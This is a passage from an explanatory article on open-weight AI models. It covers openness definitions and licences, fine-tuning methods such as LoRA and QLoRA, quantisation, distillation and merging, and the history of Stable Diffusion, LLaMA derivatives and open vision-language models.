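# The open-weight AI model ecosystem and how it speeds up experimentation

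## What an open-weight model is and how others build on it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download and run. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by a series of weight matrices, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. What the model can do depends almost entirely on these weights. Training them from scratch takes a large developer months on thousands of chips, but adjusting existing weights can take just a day on one chip. So far more people can work with a released model than could have trained it, and many of them publish altered versions. The model they start from is called the base model, and their versions are called its derivatives.

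### Degrees of openness

With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people reach the model through a website or a programming interface. That is enough for asking questions and recording answers. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out that the developer sets the terms and can retire a version of the model, after which nobody can replicate a finding that depended on it. Some developers sell further training through the interface, but in a limited form.

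Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example of a model released with its weights but not its training data and code. Moonshot published the 1.56-terabyte file of weights online on 27 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited the company for consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source". Alibaba's Qwen models are released the same way. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. Someone studying OLMo can check whether a test question was already in the training text, or retrain a small version with one source of text left out, but nobody outside Moonshot can do either with Kimi.

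Many models fall in between. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build OLMo, gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the main example in the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, since Nvidia releases much of the data but not all. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the European Open Source AI Index, score each model on fifteen features of availability, documentation and access rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. In the index's August 2026 version, OLMo is near the top and Kimi and Qwen are far down the list.

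### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the settled definition of "open source" for ordinary software. In October 2024 it published a counterpart for AI, the Open Source AI Definition. This is based on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and what the OSI calls "data information", which is enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

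The developer need not release the training data itself, but must list any data that is public or that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. For data that it cannot share, the developer need only describe where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered the data.

People disagree about whether the definition should require training data. Some hold that the data is as much the source of a model as the code is, and that a definition without it is too loose. Lambert's own working definition is stricter than the OSI's because it requires training data and code as well as weights. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, defended the OSI's compromise, arguing that sharing whole datasets is often difficult and that requiring it would exclude a good deal of development that is otherwise open. It conceded that some would disagree.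 Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted that the definition would annoy companies that publish weights but don't disclose their data, especially Meta, whose Llama models The Decoder listed among those that fail to meet it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, backed the definition even though it publishes its own training data.

The stricter camp has a point, because a description of the data lets someone build a similar model but not check what went into the original. For the models most people use, though, the dispute makes little practical difference, since their makers do not meet even the weaker rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. The ten criteria printed beside that finding are the older ones for software, so the finding is better read as a result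 about data than as a full audit against the 2024 text, although a release that fails on data fails overall. The sixteen are also only a selection, and the same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code together.

### Licences

A downloadable model still comes with a licence. Under a permissive licence, usually MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone may use, change, sell and share the model as long as they keep the notice attached. Other developers write their own terms, which Lambert does not count as open-source licences. His October 2026 list breaks down roughly as follows.

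| Type of term | What the user must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the licence notice | MIT: DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Xiaomi's MiMo. Apache 2.0: Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 |
| Revenue threshold | Sign a separate agreement above a set revenue | Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open ($20 million, for companies that sell access to the model); MiniMax M3 ($20 million a year) |
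| Branding | Display the model's name | "Built with Llama"; "Built with Muse"; "Kimi K3" above 100 million users or $20 million a month |
| Use limits | Follow the developer's acceptable-use policy | Llama, Muse, MiniMax M3, Gemma 1 to 3 |

GLM-5.3 fits none of the rows neatly: companies with more than $10 billion in revenue must pass a security review first.

Moonshot's terms show how such conditions grow. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence plus one paragraph, which required very large commercial products to show the name "Kimi K2" on screen. Maffulli (2025) raised the clause on the OSI's licence mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* ("badgeware" is an old word for software whose users must display its maker's badge). A year later the K3 licence no longer carried the MIT name. A company that sells access to the model now needs Moonshot's agreement before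 any commercial use if its revenue and its affiliates' together pass $20 million over any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause won't directly affect a university lab or a small company, but it will affect the hosting firms through which most people would reach a model this size.

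It is unclear how binding these terms are. Lambert notes that much of this has never been tested in court and that the branding requirements have largely not taken hold in practice. A permissive licence also doesn't make a model open source, because a developer can grant every right over the weights while keeping the data and training code private. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) found that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had OSI-approved licences, but added that this does not mean those models meet the OSI's definition of open source.

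### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, for example to make it follow instructions or write in the style of a legal brief. It works the same way as the original training. The model predicts the next token, software measures the error, and an optimiser nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it. This takes a lot of memory, because besides each weight, the computer has to hold that weight's gradient (the direction of the nudge) and the optimiser's running averages. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) put the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter Llama model this way at more than 780 gigabytes, or about twelve bytes per weight. Each fine-tuned model is also as big as the original, so ten specialised versions take ten times the disk space.

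Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original matrix $W_0$ exactly as it is and train two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The user picks $r$, which is called the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the addition. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

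A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in a model of seven billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536. That is 0.4% of the original, or one trained number for every 256 frozen ones.

LoRA restricts what the model can learn. Every row of $BA$ is a combination of the same eight rows of $A$, which limits the possible changes to $W_0$. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model needs only changes of this kind, and their tests supported this. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. The file that stored one adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would then need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. The user can also add $BA$ to $W_0$ once, before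 running the model, which then runs exactly as fast as the original.

Later work has shown when the guess holds. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but learned less efficiently when the data held more than the small matrices could absorb. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which control how information moves between tokens. Dettmers and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab both got better results by adapting all the layers.

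For reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and training rewards the right answers, even rank 1 was enough. The lab explains that ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each yield only 320,000 bits of information, one bit per attempt for right or wrong. A rank-1 LoRA on an eight-billion-parameter Llama has three million numbers to store them in.

However, models with equal scores can still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' weight matrices and found that the two methods produce very different structures. This difference matters to people who use LoRA to study how fine-tuning alters a model, and much less to those who only want a better score.

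### Quantisation

Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. The weights of a seven-billion-weight model therefore take 14 gigabytes, before counting any working memory, and many home graphics cards hold less than that. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same weights take 3.5 gigabytes.

Quantization works by rescaling and rounding weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and the target is 8-bit whole numbers from −127 to 127. The software multiplies every weight by 127/0.8, or 158.75, and rounds the result. A weight of 0.1 becomes 15.875, which is stored as 16, and dividing by 158.75 gives back 0.1008. A single unusually large weight makes the rounding errors larger for the rest of the group. If the largest weight were 8, the multiplier would fall to 15.875, and the same 0.1 would come back as 0.126.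 Software therefore splits each matrix into small blocks, 64 weights in QLoRA's case, and gives each block its own multiplier.

Four bits allow only sixteen different values, so their spacing matters. Dettmers and colleagues observed that trained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, so they placed the sixteen values close together near zero and farther apart towards the edges. At 32 bits per block of 64 weights, the multipliers add half a bit to every weight, or about 0.4 gigabytes on a seven-billion-parameter model. Dettmers and colleagues cut that by roughly three quarters by quantising the multipliers too. In practice, their 4-bit model of that size took about 5 gigabytes, so the 3.5 gigabytes is a minimum.

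QLoRA combines the two methods. The frozen base model is stored in memory at 4 bits, the software expands each matrix to 16 bits only when a calculation needs it, and training changes only the LoRA matrices. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on a single professional graphics card. In the researchers' tests, QLoRA performed as well as 16-bit fine-tuning. They trained more than a thousand models for the paper. The method is still in everyday use well outside AI labs. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to an open language model to work out what proteins do from their sequences.

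### Distillation and merging

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, a developer sends the teacher many thousands of prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a closed model, whether or not its owner approves. If the developer does have the weights, the student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold more information than the one token the teacher picked. The student is a separate model and may differ considerably from the teacher in size and design. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's index lists it as the base of Skywork-OR1, whose weights therefore combine the work of three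 developers.

Merging combines models without any training. The simplest merge takes two models with matrices of the same shape and averages them number by number, $W = \lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda)W_2$, where $\lambda$ sets how much each model counts. If the two models were trained separately from scratch, the result would generally be nonsense, because the same position in the matrix means something different in each. Merging tends to work when both models are fine-tuned versions of one base model and their weights are still close to it. The outcome is hard to predict, but an attempt takes little more time than copying the files, so people can try many mixtures and keep the best.

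### Mixture of experts

Most of the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, which changes the memory calculations above. In this design, many layers contain a large set of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them to process each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, each token passes through 16 of 896 experts, plus two that are always on, for 104 billion active parameters, or under 4% of the total.

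The number of active parameters roughly determines how much calculation each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the model fills, because the next token may need any of the experts. A developer can raise one without the other. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, describes an increase from 192 to 256 experts that raised total capacity while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

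This makes a very large model affordable to run per token, but only for those with enough memory to load it. Anyone may legally use K3, but rather few have the hardware to run it. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, and at half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters still need 1.4 terabytes of memory. By comparison, Miller and colleagues found that most of the open models in the research papers they examined, which were published up to 2024, had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on one graphics card or a small cluster.

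### The Hugging Face Hub

Most of these files are on the Hugging Face Hub, a website that by 2026 held more than two million models. Each model has a repository, which is a folder with a version history, and a model card, which is a text file describing the model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation explains the structured block at the top of the card, where the uploader can enter the licence, training datasets, task, test results and, in the `base_model` field, the parent of a derivative model. The Hub recognises four kinds of derivative: fine-tunes, adapters (such as LoRA files), quantised versions and merges, which can list several parents.

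These links let researchers draw family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) does so for 1.86 million models, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces 7% of downloads to models two or more rounds of adaptation away from the original. For the second paper, annotators supplemented model cards with papers and code repositories where necessary to establish details such as whether one model derived from another. The Hub's own links depend on what uploaders fill in. If the `base_model` entry is missing, the link to the parent model is missing too. The Hub also has no relation for distillation, so a student model's teacher can go unrecorded even when every field is complete.

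The licence field needs the same caution. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* finds that as models pass from parent to child, their licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. Copyleft terms require anyone who shares a modified version to keep it equally free. Uploaders generally cannot grant rights that the parent's licence withheld, so anyone planning to sell a product built on a derivative has to read the derivative's licence and those of all its ancestors.

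## 2022–2023: the first open image and language models that outsiders could adapt

*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that before late 2022, the models people downloaded from the Hugging Face Hub were small, averaging 217 million parameters, and that about three quarters of downloads went to models that classify or index data rather than generate it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, and LLaMA, a family of language models released in February 2023, brought in a much larger public. Both were good enough to be worth adapting and small enough to run on hardware that individuals owned. Every model from this period is now obsolete, and the scores matter only as a record of what people could do then and what they concluded from it.

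### Stable Diffusion and latent diffusion

Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a written description. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the start-up trained the model for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 A100 chips. Running the finished model took far less hardware. The version Stability AI released to the public on 22 August needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming cards had. Its licence allowed commercial use with some restrictions.

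A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then make a new image from pure noise. Early ones worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimated that training the strongest of them would take a single V100 chip 150 to 1,000 days. Much of that computation went into fine detail that people barely see. The researchers compressed the images first and ran the diffusion on the compressed versions, called latents.

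A separate network compresses the picture with an encoder and restores it with a decoder. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into a 64-by-64 grid, so the diffusion model handles 4,096 positions instead of 262,144. The developer trains this network once and can reuse it for any number of diffusion models.

To train the diffusion model, the software takes the latent $z$ of a captioned picture, picks a random step $t$, and adds the amount of random noise $\epsilon$ that belongs to that step. At low steps the picture is still clear, and at the highest almost nothing of it remains. The model sees the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number and the caption $y$, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction:

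$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $\tau$ is a text encoder that turns the caption into a list of vectors. The caption enters through cross-attention layers, which weight every word's vector separately for each position in the image grid, so that the words most relevant to a position influence it most.

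To generate a picture, the software fills a 64 by 64 grid with random noise, asks the model what the noise is, removes some of it, and repeats this many times. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \beta\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

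At $\beta = 1$ this is the prediction with the prompt. Higher values push the picture harder towards the prompt. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

### DreamBooth, LoRA styles and ControlNet

In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, published six days after the release, Willison (2022) listed a graphical interface, a Photoshop plug-in in development, instructions for running the model on a Mac, and a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* that someone had redrawn frame by frame in a 3D style. Willison was also uneasy that the model had been trained on copyrighted pictures without their makers' consent. Stability AI had included a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust it, and some people later used open image generators for abuse.

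Most of these early projects only ran the model. The additions that lasted changed it or built onto its internals, starting with DreamBooth, a way to train an image model to depict one particular dog, face or vase. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes three to five photographs of the subject and labels them all with a rare string of characters and the kind of thing it is, such as "a [V] dog". The string has to be rare because the model already associates ordinary words with other things. The method then fine-tunes every layer on these pictures. Because this training starts to erode the model's ability to generate other dogs, the method also trains it on about a thousand pictures of "a dog" that the original model made. On Stable Diffusion, the training takes about five minutes on one A100.

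A team at Google first built DreamBooth on Imagen, a Google model that outsiders could not download. The paper appeared in late August 2022. By 6 September, a GitHub user, XavierXiao, had opened a repository for a Stable Diffusion version, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Stable Diffusion's open weights let outsiders use a method developed inside a company. In Ruiz and colleagues' own comparison, real photographs scored 0.774 on one measure of likeness to the subject, DreamBooth on Imagen scored 0.696, and DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion scored 0.668.

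DreamBooth produced a new copy of the whole model for each subject, several gigabytes at a time. The developer Simo Ryu avoided this by applying LoRA, previously a method for language models, to Stable Diffusion. Replicate's *Introducing LoRA* reports files of about 5 megabytes and training times as short as eight minutes, compared with twenty for DreamBooth. Replicate sold the service, but it acknowledged that LoRA was worse at faces, though better at styles. People could now share styles as small files and load several at once. This works only if everyone has the same base model, because a LoRA file contains changes to particular matrices in that model.

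ControlNet dealt with a different problem, which is that words are a poor way to specify a pose or a layout. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, let the user supply a second image, such as a sketch, a stick figure or a depth map, for the output to follow. They freeze Stable Diffusion, copy the half of its diffusion network that reads the noisy latent, and train only the copy. For a block $F$ with input $x$ and control image $c$, the new output is

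$$y = F(x) + Z_2\big(F_{\text{copy}}(x + Z_1(c))\big)$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are small layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the added term is zero and the model produces the same images as before. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's output did not match the control image for thousands of training steps, then suddenly began to, usually within 10,000 steps. Training used only about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training Stable Diffusion without the addition. For depth maps, a model trained on one consumer graphics card gave results competitive with those of a model trained on a large cluster.

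ControlNet needs a copy of the network's weights and a way to add values to the network's intermediate results, so nobody could have built it through an interface that only takes text and returns pictures. A company can offer DreamBooth or LoRA training as a paid service for a closed model, but the company then decides which methods customers can use.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that diffusion models rose from under 1% of Hub downloads to 20% within a year, and that the share held by developers outside the top twenty grew from 20% to more than half over the period. Downloads don't show how many people were experimenting rather than just making pictures, but many of the popular files were adaptations by hobbyists.

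### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, and that Meta had trained the models only on publicly available data. Meta gave the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and someone leaked them within about a week. Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, dated the leak to 3 March in an internal memo, which SemiAnalysis later published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

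LLaMA had been trained only to continue text. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) looked for a cheap way to teach it to follow instructions. They started with 175 instructions written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more, with answers, for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost under $100.

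Five of the authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 to 89. With so few comparisons, chance could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. The prompts were also mostly everyday requests, such as writing emails. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca gave made-up answers more often than its teacher model, for instance getting the capital of Tanzania wrong. They later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

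Stanford's Alpaca team published the data and the recipe but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, then released Alpaca-LoRA, which used LoRA to do similar training in a few hours on one gaming graphics card. Wang's file contained only the changes to Meta's model, so people could share it without sharing the model itself. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) noted that the project could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that sold for $55.

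Vicuna, from a group at several universities, followed on 30 March. Its makers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Sernau puts the cost at $300. They used GPT-4 to grade its answers and claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Sernau, though an admirer, called this evaluation method "suspect". Vicuna still became a popular base for other work, including LLaVA, an early open model that could read images.

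### LLaMA on laptops and single graphics cards

Georgi Gerganov's program llama.cpp made LLaMA usable without a graphics card. It stored each weight in 4 bits, so the smallest LLaMA fitted in an ordinary laptop's memory. This also made the model faster, because the computer must read every weight from memory to produce each token, and the smaller weights cut the amount it reads to about a quarter. Sernau dates practical speed on a MacBook to 18 March. That may be late, since Willison had reported one second per token on an old Pixel 5 phone by 14 March in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

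Running a 4-bit model is easier than training one. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, which are usually too small to move a 4-bit weight from one of its sixteen possible values to another. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues published in May 2023, avoids this problem by freezing the 4-bit weights and training only the LoRA matrices, which are kept at 16 bits and can store small changes.

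For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Dettmers and colleagues measured 5,048 megabytes of memory for the frozen model and 26 for the LoRA matrices. Shrinking the LoRA matrices would save almost no memory, so the researchers could put them in every layer. In the rare cases when a long text would overflow the graphics card's memory, the software temporarily moves the optimiser's data to the computer's ordinary memory.

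With this method they trained Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, in 24 hours on one 48-gigabyte card. GPT-4 graded its answers to Vicuna's test prompts at 99.3% of ChatGPT's level. In a tournament on the same prompts, again judged by GPT-4, Guanaco was rated 1022, ChatGPT 966 and GPT-4 1348. Under the usual formula, those ratings mean Guanaco would win about 58% of its matches against ChatGPT and 13% against GPT-4. The two methods therefore disagreed on whether Guanaco was better than ChatGPT. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. A firmer finding was that training on 9,000 examples from the volunteer project Open Assistant made a better chatbot than training on 450,000 from an older academic collection.

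### The "no moat" memo

Sernau circulated the memo inside Google in early April 2023, and SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named him as the author and explained that the "moat" in the memo's title is an investor's term for whatever stops competitors from taking a company's business. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. He wrote that experimenting with language models, which had once required a major research organisation, now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

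Most of the memo's argument is about speed. A LoRA fine-tune cost around $100 and took less than a day, so outsiders could try many ideas while a large company tried one. The improvements could also accumulate. Each LoRA update has low rank, but the sum of many can have a higher rank, so a long series of cheap updates could in principle change a model as thoroughly as full training. Sernau expected that small models that many people kept improving would overtake giant ones, and thought the best were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He cited Stable Diffusion, which had gained interfaces, marketplaces and product integrations that OpenAI's DALL-E lacked, and urged Google to publish the weights of some small models.

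SemiAnalysis published the memo but disagreed with it, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later disagreed with it too. The costs Sernau listed were mostly sound, but the claim about quality was much weaker because it depended on preference comparisons made by people or GPT-4.

### What imitation copied

Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that kind of evidence in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMAs on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from ShareGPT and similar sources. About seventy crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. The researchers were surprised by how good the models looked.

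The imitation models did no better than the LLaMA model they had started from on any of the standard tests of factual knowledge, general academic questions and programming, and sometimes they did worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a machine-learning method with an opening overview, a list of differences and a confident summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation's was wrong throughout, but the two would look equally well organised to a crowdworker who didn't know the subject.

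Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. The imitation set was about a thousand times smaller than what a base model learns from, so it could teach LLaMA how to answer but add little knowledge. Imitation worked far better on a narrow task. When they trained only on 6,000 generated trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers, accuracy on a similar test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and they allowed that imitation could be useful to someone who already had a strong base model. They advised building better base models rather than collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

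Sernau's argument has a gap. Outsiders could adapt a model for a few hundred dollars, but nearly all of them started from one that Meta had paid to train, and its quality limited how good their versions could be. Their further progress depended on who released the next base model and on what terms.

### Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

Licence terms became more permissive within months. According to Lambert, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the French start-up Mistral released Mistral 7B in September. Meta let companies use Llama 2 commercially under its own licence, which included an acceptable-use policy. Mistral used the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such policy.

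Individuals had never worried much about LLaMA's licence because, as Sernau observed, "personal use" gave them some legal cover and nobody was likely to sue them. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B mattered most to companies, which had no such cover. A business could now build a product on an adapted model, and a hosting firm could sell access to one. Researchers also benefited, since a team like Alpaca's could now publish its full weights without asking Meta first.

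Llama 2 did not resolve one of Alpaca's legal problems. Taori and colleagues had ruled out commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competitors. Anyone who fine-tuned Llama 2 on ChatGPT's answers still had to consider those terms.

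## 2024: open language models learn to read images

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. By early 2023, anyone could download its two main parts, an image encoder (which turns a picture into lists of numbers) and a chatbot such as Vicuna. That April, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia University released LLaVA, which joined the two with one small new layer. Few of the large open model families had a version that could read images until late 2024. Between August and December that year, developers released Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision, Pixtral, Molmo and InternVL 2.5, which differ mainly in how they feed the picture into the language model and where their training data came from.

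### How LLaVA joins an image encoder to a language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) took its image encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder cuts a picture into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then combine information across patches, so each vector also reflects what surrounds its patch. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 16 rows of 16 patches, so it becomes 256 vectors.

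These vectors mean nothing to a language model, and they also have the wrong length. CLIP's have 1,024 numbers each, while a seven-billion-parameter Vicuna works with vectors of 4,096. LLaVA converts them with a single matrix:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

$Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors, one per patch, and $H_v$ holds the vectors that enter the language model. For this size of Vicuna, $W$ has about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% as many as the language model has. Vicuna then processes the converted vectors exactly as it processes word vectors, so people call them image tokens.

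In the first stage of training, the researchers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned pictures. The model received a picture with an instruction to describe it briefly, and training raised the probability of the original caption. Because only $W$ could change, it had to learn to produce vectors that Vicuna could already use. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 questions and answers about pictures.

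Few such examples existed, so the researchers generated them with a text-only version of GPT-4. For each picture, they gave it human-written captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each, and asked for a conversation, a detailed description or a question that takes several steps to answer. This is distillation, but the teacher model never received the pictures, so it could not pass on details that the captions and boxes left out. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) gives the shortage of good training examples as one reason models like LLaVA describe things that aren't in the picture.

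Six months later, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of the recipe mattered. They added changes one at a time and measured the results on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions. The original model scored 810, partly because it tended to answer yes to everything. Adding a public set of questions about pictures to the training data raised the score to 1,197. Adding a prompt sentence that asked for a single word or phrase raised it to 1,324, and replacing the single connecting matrix with a two-layer network raised it to 1,355. Most of the gain came from the data and the prompt wording. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation, the largest gain came from replacing the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna with the 13-billion-parameter version.

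The final version, LLaVA-1.5, took about 26 hours to train on eight A100 chips. Its first stage used 558,000 captioned pictures, compared with 129 million for the rival model InstructBLIP. Liu and colleagues also found that randomly discarding up to three quarters of their training mixture did little harm. A university group could therefore try a new dataset or connector and see the results by the next day.

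### From pixels to tokens

LLaVA-1.5 takes input images of 336 by 336 pixels. It divides each image into 14-pixel patches, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 tokens, as *Visual Funnel* (2025) confirms. This resolution is enough for a photograph of a dog but not for a page of text. A scanned page of 1120 by 840 pixels has to shrink to 30% of its height and width to fit, which leaves a 12-pixel letter less than 4 pixels high. Further training of the language model cannot recover detail lost before the image reaches the encoder.

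One remedy is to cut the picture into tiles. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, describe how InternVL 2.5 does this. The software picks the grid of tiles whose proportions best match the picture, resizes the picture to fit, and sends each tile of 448 by 448 pixels through the encoder separately. Each tile has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which the model combines four at a time into 256 tokens. The page above has proportions of 4 to 3, so if the settings allow at least twelve tiles, it becomes a grid of four by three. The model also receives a shrunken copy of the whole page, which shows how the tiles fit together, bringing the total to 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens.

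Splitting an image into tiles can cut a word or an object in half. Ai2's Molmo overlaps neighbouring tiles by four patches, so that the encoder gets what lies on both sides of each cut. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that resolution made more difference to their model's scores than almost anything else they tried. The model averaged 62.8% across eleven tests with one shrunken picture, 75.7% with tiles and 76.9% with overlapping tiles.

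Alibaba's *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) changed the encoder to accept a picture of any size without splitting it into tiles. The encoder produces one vector per patch, and a small network then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, which covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The 1120 by 840 page becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens, about a third of InternVL's number. A 224 by 224 picture becomes 64 tokens, plus a marker at each end.

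Mistral's Pixtral also accepts pictures at their own size, but *Pixtral 12B* (2024) describes splitting them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels without merging adjacent patches. A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens in Pixtral and about 1,370 in Qwen2-VL. More tokens preserve more detail, but each one takes up memory and room in the model's input. In both models, doubling a picture's width and height roughly quadruples the number of tokens.

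### Telling the model where each patch is

An ordinary image encoder cannot accept images of arbitrary size, because it has learned one position vector for each patch in a fixed grid. CLIP's 336-pixel version has 576 of these vectors, so a larger image would have patches without one. Qwen2-VL and Pixtral both replace the vectors with rotary position encoding, which language models already used to represent word order.

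In an attention layer, each patch has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and the dot product of one patch's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. Rotary encoding takes the numbers of each vector in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the patch's position. For a query in row $i$ and a key in row $j$, with $R$ standing for rotation and $\theta$ for the angle per row,

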